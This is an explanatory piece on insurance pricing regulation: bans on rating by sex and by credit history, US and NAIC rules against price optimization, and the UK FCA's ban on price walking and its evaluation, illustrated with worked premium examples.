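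*End to gender discrimination*, an article by another law firm, HFW, notes that the ruling applies even where statistics clearly link sex to claims or length of life. They did in car insurance. National Law Review put the average claim at £4,400 for an 18-year-old British man and £2,700 for a woman of the same age. Young men also crashed more often. Young women had paid up to 40 percent less than young men, according to Actuarial Post's *‘Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU*.

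A ban that leaves total premiums unchanged therefore raises women's prices and lowers men's. In the invented example, removing sex raises women's average premium from $430 to $514 and lowers men's from $670 to $586. Before the real ban took effect, one British insurer predicted that women under 25 could pay 25 percent more, or perhaps £400 a year. In 2016 the politician Michael Gove said that the court had increased the price of insurance for women. Newcastle University (2016) replied that the court could not set insurance prices and had not done so. Both claims are partly true, because the court made the rule and insurers then set the prices.

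The 25 percent figure was a forecast, and average premiums before and after the ban are a poor test of it because other changes would have shifted prices even without the ban. Regional differences, for example in injury claims, increasingly affected British premiums, and the industry had moved from 20 standard vehicle groups to 50. The finer groups could also make the car a better proxy for sex.

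Occupation was another possible proxy. In a presentation to Irish actuaries, Grennan (2012) asked whether nursing justified a lower premium in its own right or merely indicated that the driver was probably a woman. If occupation is partly a sign of sex, the algebra implies that an insurer that refits its model without sex will charge more for male-dominated occupations and less for female-dominated ones. The shift should be largest among young drivers, because their risks differ most by sex. The insurer could do this even if it wasn't looking for a substitute for sex.

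A young woman who worked as an engineer could then see her premium rise twice, first when insurers stopped using her sex and again when they charged more for her job, while a male nurse's premium could fall twice.

Some insurers had a better substitute for a customer's sex than occupation. Actuarial Post expected the ban to have the least effect on customers with "black box" policies, which base the premium on how a person drives, so that a careful young man can get a lower price and a reckless young woman may have to pay more. Like the roof inspections that replaced age limits on houses in Milwaukee, the black box measures risk more directly.

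### Credit history as a rating factor

All major American car insurers were using *credit-based insurance scores* by 2007. These scores summarize a person's borrowing record, including late payments, debts and the age of accounts. Insurers use them to predict claims rather than missed premiums.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) tested these scores on car insurance policies from five companies that held 27 percent of the market. After accounting for age, driving history and other standard factors, companies paid 1.7 times as much in property damage claims for customers in the lowest tenth of scores as for those in the highest tenth. The scores could not identify which individuals would crash, since even customers in the lowest tenth filed only 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars.

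The FTC could not establish why the scores predicted claims. People with poor credit might neglect car repairs, but that could explain only a small part of the difference in costs. If it explained most of the difference, the scores would matter much less for new cars. Among the newest cars, drivers in the lowest tenth of scores cost insurers 1.68 times as much as those in the highest tenth, compared with 1.81 times as much among the oldest cars.

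Adding scores to the model raised predicted costs by an average of 10 percent for Black customers and 4.2 percent for Hispanic customers. It lowered them by 1.6 percent for white customers and 4.9 percent for Asian customers.

To measure how much of this was a proxy effect, the FTC used a procedure much like Pope and Sydnor's. It estimated the effect of the scores in a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, then left those three out when it predicted costs. The increase fell from 10 to 8.9 percent for Black customers and from 4.2 to 3.5 percent for Hispanic customers. Scores also predicted claims among people of the same race, so they were not only a proxy for race.

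The FTC concluded that the scores had little effect as a proxy for race. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) drew the opposite conclusion from the same report and objected that the industry had handpicked the data. The five companies did supply the policy records, but the FTC checked them against a separate claims database and again found that people with lower scores cost insurers more.

The two sides also disagree about what matters. Black customers would still see an 8.9 percent increase if the proxy effect were removed. Part of the gap in scores may come from unequal access to ordinary lenders, and the FTC noted that some people have low scores because they have had little chance to build a credit history.

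If premiums follow predicted costs and insurers collect the same total, a ban on scores would raise premiums for 59 percent of customers, including more than a third of Black customers. In the same figures, using scores lowered predicted costs for this group by a median of 13 percent and raised them for the other 41 percent by a median of 16 percent.

The group that would pay more under a ban also includes many people with little money. Among customers in low- and moderate-income neighborhoods, 15 percent were in the lowest tenth of scores and 8 percent were in the highest tenth. Even on a small pension, Ruth, the 70-year-old driver, would pay more under a ban if she had never missed a bill.

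As of June 2006, three states barred insurers from using credit history in car insurance: Hawaii by statute, and California and Massachusetts through rate regulation. New Jersey had allowed it again after an earlier ban. Maryland barred insurers from using credit history to underwrite existing customers or set their rates, while Oregon barred them from using it to drop existing customers or raise their rates.

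Many other states followed a model law that forbids insurers from raising a premium or refusing a policy solely because of credit. An insurer can comply by considering another factor too, so this restriction barely limits how much credit affects the price.

### Washington's short ban

In Washington State, poor credit could raise a driver's premium more than many accidents would. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) found that drivers with perfect driving records but poor credit paid 36 percent more at American Family and 185 percent more at State Farm than they would have with better credit.

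Washington's legislature considered banning the use of credit history in insurance pricing in 2021 but rejected the ban. The state's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, then imposed one by emergency rule, arguing that the pandemic and its relief programs had made credit histories unreliable. The rule covered car, home and renters' insurance from June 2021. A court overturned it that October. In August 2022, another court decision ended Kreidler's attempt to replace it.

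In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured the ban's effect on home insurance prices. They followed the same mortgages from one renewal to the next, which accounts for lasting differences between homes and owners. During the ban, annual premiums fell by about $175 for the fifth of owners with the lowest credit scores and rose by about $100 for the fifth with the highest, relative to premiums for owners with middling credit. The ban removed around 70 percent of the price gap associated with credit, but the gap had returned to its old size by September 2022.

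Owners did not noticeably change their coverage or deductibles, so the lower prices did not come from buying less insurance. The remaining 30 percent of the gap may reflect permitted variables related to credit, or insurers that had not fully adopted the rule. The study did not cover car insurance, where different variables could take the place of credit.

The form of the ban may have helped. Washington let insurers replace each credit factor with a "neutral factor" that kept total premiums the same. An insurer that did only this kept its other multipliers from the model that included credit. In effect, it estimated the model with credit and then predicted as if everyone had average credit, as Pope and Sydnor recommend. If the ban had lasted, insurers might have refitted their models and let other variables pick up more of credit's effect.

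Longer-running bans suggest that home insurers can't fully replace credit scores with other variables. California, Massachusetts and Maryland have barred insurers from using credit to price home insurance since the early 2000s. In those states, homeowners with the lowest scores pay about $170 a year more than those with the highest, compared with about $382 elsewhere, after Blonz and colleagues account for coverage, deductibles and disaster risk. Other features of these states' regulation could explain some of the difference, but insurers there have had two decades to find a replacement for credit.

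Critics of the Washington rule emphasized the customers who paid more. The Chronicle's *New rule forces Washington residents with good credit to pay more* explained that insurers had to offset reductions for some customers with increases for others. A spokesman quoted by PIA Western Alliance, an insurance agents' group, said premiums across the state "shot up". The mortgage study cannot test that claim because it compares credit groups in the same month, so an increase that affected everyone equally would not appear in its results.

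### When removing an input helps

Before banning a variable, a regulator can test how well the remaining inputs predict it. If they predict it well, insurers will be able to recover most of the information the ban removes. The regulator should also estimate prices by refitting the model without the variable, because setting the variable's coefficient to zero would not show how the other coefficients change to make up for it.

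A ban on a variable is easier to enforce when using the variable leaves a record. Insurers often buy credit-based scores from credit reporting agencies, so an examiner can look for the purchase. A machine-learning model that combines hundreds of permitted variables to estimate someone's finances leaves no such record.

Whether removing a variable is enough also depends on the purpose of the ban. The European court objected to charging a person more because of sex, and insurers met that objection by giving the same quote to two people who differed only in sex. Men could still pay more on average without violating that principle. Deleting the protected trait may do little to narrow the difference between groups, and American insurers generally do not use race anyway. To narrow the difference, the regulator would have to restrict the variables that produce it, such as credit or territory. The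 Consumer Federation of America (2023) blames both for disproportionately high car insurance premiums in communities of color. Restricting them makes prices less accurate, and some of the people who then pay more will be poor or members of the groups the rule was meant to help.

A variable can also have both a permitted use and a forbidden one. The FTC found that how long a customer had been with a company helped predict claims. The same information helps a retention model predict who will accept a price increase, so a regulator who wants to stop insurers from charging loyal customers more may have to restrict how they use the variable instead of removing it.

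## Banning prices based on willingness to pay

Since 2014, regulators in many American states have told insurers that they may base prices on expected claims and expenses but not on a customer's willingness to pay.

Most of these regulators acted without a new law. Almost every state already prohibited unfairly discriminatory rates, so a regulator could issue a *bulletin*, a notice that explains how the agency interprets the law. Maryland issued the first bulletin on price optimization on October 31, 2014, five months after it disapproved Allstate's plan. It gave insurers until January 1, 2015 to end the practice and file new rates, according to the NAIC. Ohio followed in early 2015 with a deadline of June 30. In February, California's regulator sent a notice to more than 750 insurers and gave them six months to adjust their rates, Insurance Journal reported.

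The regulators' descriptions of what they forbid differ enough that a price could be legal in one state and illegal in another.

### Motives, variables and results

Suppose again that an insurer charges Ruth $900 and Leo $800 for the same risk. A regulator could object to the insurer's motive, which was to charge Ruth as much as she would tolerate. It could object to the variable the insurer used to set her price, which was her predicted chance of leaving. Or it could object to the result, a $100 difference in price with no difference in cost.

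The NAIC summarized most of the early bulletins. In *The Use of Price Optimization in Insurance Ratemaking*, a 2015 report for Connecticut's legislature, Kaminski Leduc cited Delaware's bulletin to explain the goal of price optimization.

| State | What the regulator described | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Varying rates by factors other than the risk of loss, such as willingness to pay more | Variable |
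| Ohio | Varying premiums by factors unrelated to risk, in order to charge the most the market will bear | Variable and motive |
| California | Setting rates by one person's or group's willingness to pay more than another | Variable |
| Florida | Using data unrelated to expected cost, when rate differences should reflect material differences in cost | Variable and result |
| Delaware | Aiming to charge the most a person will tolerate before shopping around or leaving | Motive |

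Motive is the hardest of these to prove. Allstate, for example, said it was maximizing retention, an objective that can single out the same customers as maximizing profit. Virginia's regulator addressed this problem in a 2016 letter, described in Insurance Journal's *Virginia Reminds Insurers* (2016). The regulator rejected techniques meant to maximize retention, profitability, premium volume or market share by predicting how large a price increase an individual will tolerate.

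Virginia also rejected prices based on a customer's predicted long-term profitability, where the prediction depends on the chance of renewal. This rules out pricing by customer lifetime value, even when it would help the customer. For example, an insurer could not give Omar, who is likely to stay for years, a small discount to make sure he does.

An examiner can check whether an insurer uses a banned variable, but the ban has to be worded precisely. Taken literally, Maryland's phrase about factors other than the risk of loss would forbid a discount for paying a year's premium at once, which saves the insurer billing costs. Ohio's bulletin avoids this problem by referring to characteristics unrelated to "risk of loss or expense."

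An insurer can also argue, as Allstate did in Georgia, that it used only permitted variables. This argument fails under California's definition, which covers the use of willingness to pay however the insurer estimates it. The definition also applies to groups, so an insurer cannot avoid it by raising the price for a whole class of loyal customers.

A regulator can ban a pricing result without knowing what the insurer intended or how its software works. Washington State's regulator reasoned that a customer's unwillingness to shop around does not make them more expensive to insure. The state treats price optimization as unfairly discriminatory to the extent that it produces premiums unrelated to cost and risk. But a regulator needs a reliable estimate of expected cost to apply this test, and that estimate usually comes from the insurer.

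### How many states banned it?

Published counts of the states with these bans differ, mostly because they were published at different times. Kaminski Leduc counted 12 states and the District of Columbia in the fall of 2015. In May 2016, Insurance Journal listed 18 states and the District. The additional states were Alaska, Colorado, Connecticut, Minnesota, Missouri and Virginia. Accounts published in 2020 still put the total at at least 18 states and the District.

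The lists differ partly over what counts as a ban. The NAIC dated Virginia's policy to July 2015, when it appeared in a handbook for insurers, but Insurance Journal counted the state only after the commissioner's letter in April 2016. Neither list includes New York, whose regulator warned that the practice could be illegal and demanded information from insurers but did not ban it.

Michigan issued a bulletin in 2024, and Texas and West Virginia followed in 2026, which brings the total to at least 21 states and the District of Columbia. Other states may also forbid the practice, since some regulators told the NAIC that their existing laws were sufficient without a bulletin.

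### The NAIC's compromise

In its November 2015 white paper on price optimization, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) declined to recommend a definition of the term. Companies used it for many activities, including retention models, profit maximization and analysis of competitors' prices. The NAIC instead asked states to apply their existing rate standards, whatever an insurer called its method. Its full membership adopted the paper in April 2016.

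Besides recommending equal premiums for customers with the same risk profile, the NAIC listed four practices, in paragraph 48, that it considered unfairly discriminatory:

- price elasticity of demand
- propensity to shop for insurance
- retention adjustments at an individual level
- a policyholder's propensity to ask questions or file complaints

It put the same list in a model bulletin that states could adopt. The bulletin's example of a forbidden method is using a customer's response to past premium increases to predict how large an increase the customer will accept next. Allstate's renewal model in Maryland had used the three previous premium changes.

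But the NAIC let insurers choose a rate between the current and indicated ones if the choice reflected expected losses and expenses. They could also go outside that range if they disclosed the rate and showed that it was consistent with actuarial principles and state law.

The same price can therefore be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the reason for it. Suppose a class of drivers pays $700 and the indicated premium is $840. The insurer might choose $770 because its actuary doubts that a recent rise in claims will last. It might also choose $770 because these drivers would leave at $840, while charging $840 to another class with the same costs because its members would stay. An examiner who sees only the three figures for the first class cannot tell which reason the insurer had.

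### The actuaries' objection

The American Academy of Actuaries objected to the list as soon as the NAIC's task force had approved it. The academy argued that the list seemed to allow retention adjustments that were not individual but forbid any use of price elasticity, the information on which insurers normally base those adjustments.

The academy also questioned the phrase "at an individual level." An insurer might cap every renewal increase at 20 percent, or move every premium 70 percent of the way to its new level. Either rule is the same for everyone, but a computer applies it to one policy at a time.

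The academy proposed forbidding elasticity analysis and retention adjustments only when they were "based on individual policyholder characteristics," and also forbidding the use of an individual's propensity to shop. It would have left the item on questions and complaints unchanged. Insurers could then have considered the elasticity of a class or territory, as the academy believed they had long done, and states could still have adopted stricter rules. The NAIC kept its original wording.

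Consumer groups had rejected the broader case for price optimization before the academy wrote its letter. The Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Economic Justice told the NAIC there was no evidence that price optimization made rates more stable or reduced long-term costs. Insurers had chosen rates below the indicated level for decades without it. The groups also argued that wanting to avoid disruption could not excuse unfair discrimination, and that customers who saw the true cost of their insurance could shop around.

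The academy was right that the list is badly drafted. Price elasticity is a measurement, and the NAIC did not specify which uses of it are illegal. But the academy's wording has a larger gap, because it would still let insurers overcharge a whole class of loyal customers. The proposed line between individuals and classes is also hard to draw. Age, for example, describes an individual policyholder but is also one of the most common ways to define a class.

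### Three difficult cases

Expected costs have risen by 12 percent in two territories where customers pay $1,000. A pricing manager raises premiums by the full 12 percent in the east but only 6 percent in the west, on a hunch that western customers always shop around. Eastern customers now pay $60 more than western ones for the same expected cost.

The manager used no model or personal data. California's definition would still cover the decision, because it applies to a group's willingness to pay. It is less clear whether Ohio's would, since its bulletin focuses on data about particular policyholders. The NAIC's working definition of price optimization requires "sophisticated tools and models," but its list of unfair practices includes pricing based on customers' propensity to shop, with no exception for prices based on guesses about it.

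Software can tailor prices to willingness to pay more finely than a manager can, and for more people, which gives regulators a reason to worry about it more. But software is also easier to investigate, because a regulator can demand an optimizer's settings, whereas a manager may never write down the reason for a price.

An insurer introduces a new rating plan and limits every renewal increase to 20 percent. A customer who currently pays $600 has an indicated premium of $900 under the plan. She pays $720 after one renewal, $864 after two and the full $900 after three. A new customer with the same risk profile pays $900 immediately.

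The two customers pay different prices for the same risk, but the NAIC accepts temporary differences of this kind. Its white paper describes caps that usually end within three renewals, and its model bulletin allows these caps when insurers apply them on a group basis. The British renewal rule addresses a different problem, in which existing customers pay more than new ones.

A cap on premium increases becomes price optimization if it depends on who is likely to leave. Suppose an insurer limits increases to 20 percent for customers who rarely shop around and 8 percent for everyone else. If two customers each pay $600 and have an indicated premium of $900, the one who rarely shops around would pay $720 at the next renewal, and the other would pay $648. A regulator should therefore ask how the insurer chose the cap and whether everyone gets the same one.

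Even a uniform cap may leave other customers paying more. If it saves 100 customers $180 each and the insurer recovers the money from 900 others, each of those 900 pays $20 extra. The NAIC advised regulators to consider this effect, along with the size of the cap and how long it lasts.

An insurer's rating plan multiplies a base rate of $700 by a factor for the driver's age. The current factor is 1.00 for two age groups, and the indicated factor, which reflects expected costs, is 1.20 for both. A demand model predicts that older drivers will stay if their premiums rise and younger ones will leave, so the insurer selects 1.18 for the older group and 1.04 for the younger.

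| | Current premium | Indicated premium | Selected premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older drivers | $700 | $840 | $826 |
| Younger drivers | $700 | $840 | $728 |

Older drivers pay $98 more for the same expected cost. The academy's wording would probably still allow this plan if the insurer estimated demand only by class. Age is part of the risk profile, so everyone with the same profile pays the same premium, and both selected premiums are between the current and indicated ones.

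Paragraph 48 forbids it, at least if "price elasticity of demand" covers classes as well as individuals. California's definition also forbids it. Florida's standard does too, and applying it doesn't require examining the demand model, because the price difference between the two groups does not reflect a difference in cost.

Insurers told the NAIC that criticism of price optimization applied only to individual pricing, not to the ratebook form. The example shows why that defense is too broad. The NAIC also recommended against classes so small that their claims records are unreliable. This limit makes it harder to imitate individual pricing with a ratebook, but it would not help the older drivers in the example, because there could be thousands of them.

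### Allstate after Maryland

After Maryland's decision, Allstate renamed its multiplier and proposed it in at least 39 states, according to the 2020 investigation by The Markup and Consumer Reports. Georgia and Florida refused it. Florida had issued a notice in 2015, but Georgia was not on Insurance Journal's list of states with bulletins.

In 2020, Allstate's documents in at least 10 states still cited retention models. In some other states, the company had removed those models but kept the same kind of multiplier. A regulator therefore can't reliably tell from a factor's name whether a multiplier of 1.067 is price optimization or ordinary smoothing, and has to find out how the insurer chose the premium behind it.

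Allstate also faced proceedings in California that alleged $1 billion in overcharges. The size of such a claim depends on whether one subtracts other customers' discounts. Suppose Ruth and Leo each have an indicated premium of $800, but Ruth pays $850 and Leo pays $750. A claim on behalf of overcharged customers would include Ruth's extra $50, while an estimate of the insurer's gain would subtract Leo's $50 discount and come to zero.

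### New rules in 2026

On September 1, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott announced that the state's insurance department had told companies that price optimization violates Texas law. The notice applies to every product the department regulates, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas Insurers Warned Against Illegal 'Price Optimization' Practices* (2026).

Governor Abbott's directive defined the practice as using personal data unrelated to the insured risk to set rates, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The department's bulletin forbids prices based on factors unrelated to risk or the company's expenses, including whether a customer is likely to shop or accept a higher price (WTAW's *Texas Department of Insurance Reminds Insurers That Texas Prohibits Discriminatory Rates*). The bulletin is more likely than the directive to cover the ratebook above, since the insurer might have used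 only average retention by age group.

Abbott presented the ban as part of an effort to make property insurance more affordable and noted that the average homeowner's premium in Texas had risen 79 percent in six years. A ban could reduce what loyal customers pay, but if insurers recover the money from people who shop around, the average premium will stay the same. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* calls the practice a type of "surveillance pricing."

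Michigan went further and passed a law. The Michigan Department of Insurance and Financial Services had declared price optimization illegal in a March 2024 bulletin (*DIFS Issues Bulletin to Lower Costs, Protect Michiganders from Discrimination*, 2024). In June 2026, a department official told a Senate committee that the new bill was meant to put that bulletin into statute (Civic Media, *Moss introduces bill to ban ‘predatory’ price optimization by insurance companies*, 2026). Once the ban is in statute, a later regulator can no longer withdraw it without the legislature.

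The original text, LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 1013* (2026), prohibited car and home insurers from basing prices on factors unrelated to the risk of loss. Its examples of prohibited practices included charging the most the market would bear and using any measure of elasticity for a consumer or a group. It also prohibited insurers from using price optimization to decide whom to accept, a decision that the NAIC's white paper had left out.

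Legislators narrowed the definition of price optimization before the bill passed. According to the legislative history *2026 Senate Bill 1013 / Public Act 98* (2026), the Senate rejected an amendment in July that would have limited the ban to rates higher than actuaries could justify. In August, the House added a similar condition, defining price optimization as charging according to a customer's price tolerance in a way that produces adjustments "not actuarially justified." The House passed the bill 97 to 7, and the Senate accepted the change 32 to 2. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed it on September 21, and it took effect that day.

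The condition matters because an indicated premium is an estimate. Suppose an actuary considers anything from $740 to $860 a reasonable estimate for either Ruth or Leo. The insurer charges Ruth $850 because she will stay and Leo $750 because he might leave. The original bill would have forbidden this. Under the amended definition, the insurer can argue that both prices are actuarially justified, whatever its reason for choosing them. The NAIC's white paper had left states to decide whether an actuarial indication had to be a single figure or could be any value within a statistical range.

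Ruth may still have some protection from Michigan's older law on unfair discrimination. It requires insurers to justify a difference between two rates for the same coverage by showing a difference in losses, expenses or the uncertainty of loss. The insurer would have to explain why Ruth pays $100 more than Leo, even if each price is reasonable on its own.

In an October bulletin from the West Virginia Offices of the Insurance Commissioner, Commissioner Erin Hunter wrote that some insurers "may be using" price optimization in the state, but she did not identify any. The industry questioned the need for the bulletin. Rabb (2026), in *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*, reports that a spokesman for the Insurance Information Institute said its researchers had found no American property or casualty insurer that used "this discriminatory practice," and that State Farm denied using it.

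These denials are hard to compare with the 2013 Earnix survey, in which nearly half of the large car insurers said they optimized prices. Some insurers may have stopped, while others may still adjust rates by class to improve retention but no longer call it price optimization, or may not consider it discriminatory.

### Blocked filings and lower prices

Blocking a rating plan does not necessarily lower what customers pay. When Maryland rejected Allstate's plan, premiums stayed where they were until the company filed another one. The decision spared some customers a large increase, but those who were already overpaying got no refund.

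Average premiums also wouldn't show whether a ban worked, because the insurer could stop discriminating between Ruth and Leo by charging both $850. The useful measure is how much more the insurer charges customers who are unlikely to leave than other customers with the same expected cost.

Because states issued their bulletins at different times, researchers could compare how this gap changed in states with and without a bulletin. Blonz and colleagues studied Washington's ban on credit history in a similar way. To study price optimization, researchers would also need each customer's expected cost and some measure of loyalty, such as years with the company. An insurer that sells in both kinds of state would be especially informative, because its gap should narrow only where the ban applies.

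The comparison could understate the effect if a bulletin in one state led insurers to change their methods everywhere. It might also show no effect because few insurers in a state had optimized prices to begin with. The Insurance Information Institute's statement that nobody optimizes prices now would be true in either case, so it is not evidence that the bans lowered anyone's premium.

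## Tying renewal prices to new customers' prices

Since January 1, 2022, a UK insurer offering to renew a home or motor policy may not charge more than the *equivalent new business price*, which is what it would charge the same person as a new customer. This rule compares two prices, whereas the American bans often leave a regulator to work out why an insurer chose a price.

### The penalty for staying

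*Price walking* means raising a customer's price at each renewal because the customer has stayed. The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) cites the regulator's earlier market study, in which new customers paid an average of £285 for motor insurance for a typical level of risk, while people who had been with their insurer for more than five years paid £370.

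Age was the characteristic most closely linked to staying with the same insurer. When the FCA made the rule, it reported that motor customers under 45 had been with their insurer for less than two years on average, and those aged 65 or over for more than four. People who paid high premiums were also less likely to understand how renewing affected their price. Some insurers made it harder to leave, for example by requiring customers to phone to stop a policy from renewing automatically.

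The high renewal prices helped fund discounts for new customers. Suppose a policy costs an insurer £470 a year. The insurer charges new customers £440 and loses £30 on each, because it expects to charge those who stay £540. Customers who understand how this works switch insurers every year, which takes up their time and forces insurers to keep spending money to replace them.

Under a ban, insurers could recover the lost revenue by charging new customers more. The FCA still expected the average price to fall, because insurers would spend less on replacing customers and would have to compete on long-term prices. It forecast that consumers would save £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion on motor insurance. It had first estimated a total of £3.7 billion, but raised the figure after finding an error in its code.

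### Checking a renewal quote

Suppose Ruth lives in Britain and first bought her car insurance through a price comparison website. On the day her insurer prepares her renewal notice, it would charge a new customer with the same details £600 through that website and include a £40 shopping voucher. The voucher has a definite monetary value, so the insurer must subtract it, which makes the equivalent new business price £560.

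The rule allows a renewal offer of £560 but not one of £590, even though £590 is below the advertised price and even if Ruth paid £620 last year.

The insurer must assume that Ruth came through the channel she originally used. The FCA's *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing* treats each comparison website as a separate channel. If new customers who telephone pay £650, the insurer cannot use that figure as Ruth's limit. It may charge her less than the limit.

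The rule does not cap increases. If Ruth has an accident and a new customer with her record would now pay £720 after the voucher, the insurer may charge her £720. The insurer must also take account of anything it has learned that shows she is a lower risk, such as data from a device that records her driving.

Some incentives are harder to value. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules* gives the example of a free MOT, the annual British vehicle test, that costs the insurer £30 but would cost the customer £60. If Ruth's insurer offered new customers this instead of the voucher, her limit would be £570 using the insurer's cost or £540 using the customer's. The FCA does not prescribe either, but tells insurers to consider whether using their own cost would systematically favor new customers. A chance to win back the premium does not count as an incentive, so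 Ruth's limit would stay at £600 even if new customers got a 1-in-20 chance of a £600 refund, which is worth £30 on average.

An insurer could also try to avoid the comparison by no longer selling Ruth's product to new customers. Under the rules, such a product is a *closed book*, and the insurer must use the price of a similar product it still sells, adjusted for differences in cover and cost. A product that has been on sale for at least five years generally counts as closed if new customers hold no more than 7.5 percent of its policies. If the insurer sells nothing similar, it still must not systematically charge people more for having stayed longer.

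### The rest of the package

Other rules block some ways around the price limit. An insurer may not charge higher fees at renewal than at first purchase. It also should not transfer existing customers to a new company or sell them a superficially different product if the main effect is to raise their prices.

Customers must be able to cancel automatic renewal through every channel they could use to buy the policy. This rule applies to most general insurance, but not to private health or pet insurance, where a customer who let a policy lapse by mistake could lose cover for an existing condition. Separate rules require insurance products to offer fair value, meaning that the price is reasonable for the insurer's costs and the quality of the cover and service.

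The package also included two oversight remedies. Insurers had to send the FCA data on the prices paid by customers who had stayed for different lengths of time. One senior manager at each insurer had to attest each year that the company complied with the pricing rules and did not discriminate against long-standing customers, or explain why they could not. The FCA planned to hold both the manager and the company to account if it found that price walking had continued.

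The attestation lasted only a few years. In 2025 the FCA proposed abolishing it as part of a wider cut in paperwork, saying there were "more proportionate ways" to keep managers accountable, according to Insurance Age's *FCA looks at removing further unnecessary data reporting*. It removed the requirement that August (FCA, 2025). The FCA kept the data returns, although Wieckowski, Player and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Simplifying the insurance rules* that it might change them for the 2027 reporting period.

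### Prices before and after

In July 2025 the FCA published its evaluation of the package, *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). It used records from 16 home insurers, which together held about 80 percent of the home market, and 13 motor insurers, which held about 57 percent of the motor market. Each company supplied data on roughly a tenth of its customers from January 2019 to March 2024, for a total of about 7.8 million home records and 11.7 million motor records.

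| Average price | New customers | Existing customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2019–2021 | £176.64 | £272.02 | Existing customers paid £95.38 more |
| Home, 2022–early 2024 | £222.36 | £271.53 | Existing customers paid £49.17 more |
| Motor, 2019–2021 | £458.24 | £437.48 | New customers paid £20.76 more |
| Motor, 2022–early 2024 | £569.38 | £460.19 | New customers paid £109.19 more |

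The gap between new and existing customers' home insurance prices nearly halved, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Their average price rose by £45.72, while existing customers' fell by 49 pence. Existing customers probably benefited by more than 49 pence, because rebuilding and repair costs were rising quickly and would otherwise have pushed up their premiums too.

In motor insurance, the gap between new and existing customers' prices widened. The FCA counts this as a success because long-standing motor customers are cheaper to insure. In an invented example with similar prices, a new customer cost £420 to insure and paid £460 before the rule, while an existing customer cost £340 and paid £440. Afterward, costs had risen to £500 and £390, and prices to £570 and £460. The price gap grew from £20 to £110. But the insurer used to earn £40 from the new customer and £100 from the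 existing one, and now earned £70 from each.

The expected margin, which is the share of the price left after expected claims, is better evidence of this than the price gap, which could also widen if new customers had become riskier. Before the rule, the margin rose the longer a customer had stayed. Afterward it rose much less steeply in both markets, though long-standing customers still produced somewhat higher margins. Chan and colleagues warn that several insurers changed how they calculated expected claims during the period, and that the pandemic made the years before the rule unusual.

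### Estimating the effect on average prices

Inflation pushed up premiums after 2022, so the researchers had to estimate what people would have paid without the rule. The rule applied to every insurer from the same date, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. The researchers instead compared how prices changed in parts of the market where price walking had been common and in parts where it had been rare. This is a form of *difference-in-differences*, which estimates an effect from the difference between two groups' changes.

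They sorted policies into about 15,000 groups that shared an underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover, and kept those with enough data. In each group they measured how much the margin rose with each extra year a customer had stayed, after accounting for the customer's age, area and product. They then tested whether prices rose more slowly after January 2022 in the groups where this increase in margin had been high.

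Suppose margins used to rise by 4 percentage points a year in grouping A and not at all in grouping B. After the rule, average prices rise by £20 in A and £30 in B. If prices in A would otherwise have risen as much as those in B, the rule lowered them by £10, or £2.50 for each percentage point of price walking. The actual estimate for motor insurance was a reduction of £2.47 per point. Price walking in motor insurance fell by about 2.7 points on average, and multiplying the two gives the evaluation's main result, a reduction of £6.63 per policy (95 percent confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59).

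The saving is about 1.3 percent of the average motor premium after the rule, or £185 million a year across 27.9 million policies. Assuming the saving lasts ten years, and discounting later years by 3.5 percent annually, Chan and colleagues estimate a total of £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The forecast of £2.5 billion for motor insurance is within that range but well above the central estimate.

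They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices, where the FCA had forecast the other £1.7 billion of savings. The effect may have been too small for the method to detect. Competition may also have been weaker in home insurance, where the ten largest companies had about 80 percent of the market, compared with 65 percent in motor insurance.

The motor result is fragile because it assumes that the rule did not affect prices in groupings like B. Suppose that prices would have risen by £20 everywhere without the rule, and that insurers added another £10 in B to replace income they had lost elsewhere. Customers in A would have saved nothing and customers in B would have paid £10 more, yet the method would show a £10 saving in A because prices rose by £10 less there than in B. The FCA says in its annex that it "cannot have full confidence" in this assumption.

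The result's statistical significance also depends on how the researchers analyzed the data. The estimate was significant in their preferred version, which leaves out the most extreme prices. It still pointed to lower prices but was no longer significant when they kept all the prices, removed fewer extreme ones, added control variables or used a simpler measure of price walking. The confidence interval is probably also too narrow, because it ignores the uncertainty in the measure of price walking.

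Another result in the annex is hard to reconcile with the FCA's explanation. The rule should have raised new customers' prices most where price walking had been heaviest, because insurers there had been offering the biggest introductory discounts. But in motor insurance, new customers' prices rose less in the groupings with more price walking than in the others. One possible reason is that comparison websites accounted for 42 percent of sales in those groupings and only 5 percent in the others. Prices on those websites might have changed differently even without the rule, though prices in the two sets of groupings had moved in parallel before it.

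Other errors could have made the estimate too low. Many insurers told the FCA that they had changed their pricing before the deadline, so the "before" period may already include some of the effect.

The evidence that price walking declined is therefore much stronger than the evidence that average prices fell. Luke Sibieta provided an academic peer review, but the FCA was assessing its own rule. An independent estimate would require similar records of expected claims, which the FCA obtained from insurers.

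### Breaches and lawful differences

Most of the breaches that FCA supervisors found were technical errors, such as a computer system failing to update the price when a customer's details changed. A few companies had misunderstood the rules, but supervisors saw no evidence of deliberate avoidance. The companies compensated the affected customers.

Supervisors also investigated insurers whose margins still rose with tenure, the time a customer had stayed. The supervisors generally accepted the explanation that different kinds of customer stay for different lengths of time. Suppose an insurer signs up 1,000 customers who compare prices carefully, at a margin of £20 each, and 1,000 who do not, at £80 each. Half of the first group and 90 percent of the second renew each year. After three renewals, 125 of the first group and 729 of the second remain. The average margin has risen from £50 to £71,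 although the margin on each customer has not increased and everyone pays the equivalent new business price.

Whether this is acceptable depends on why the second group paid £80. In guidance revised in September 2024, the FCA said insurers may breach the rules by using factors closely correlated with tenure, even if they do not use tenure itself. Consistently higher margins for long-standing customers are "an important indication" of discrimination, and the insurer must justify them on legitimate grounds, such as the higher cost of a particular sales channel.

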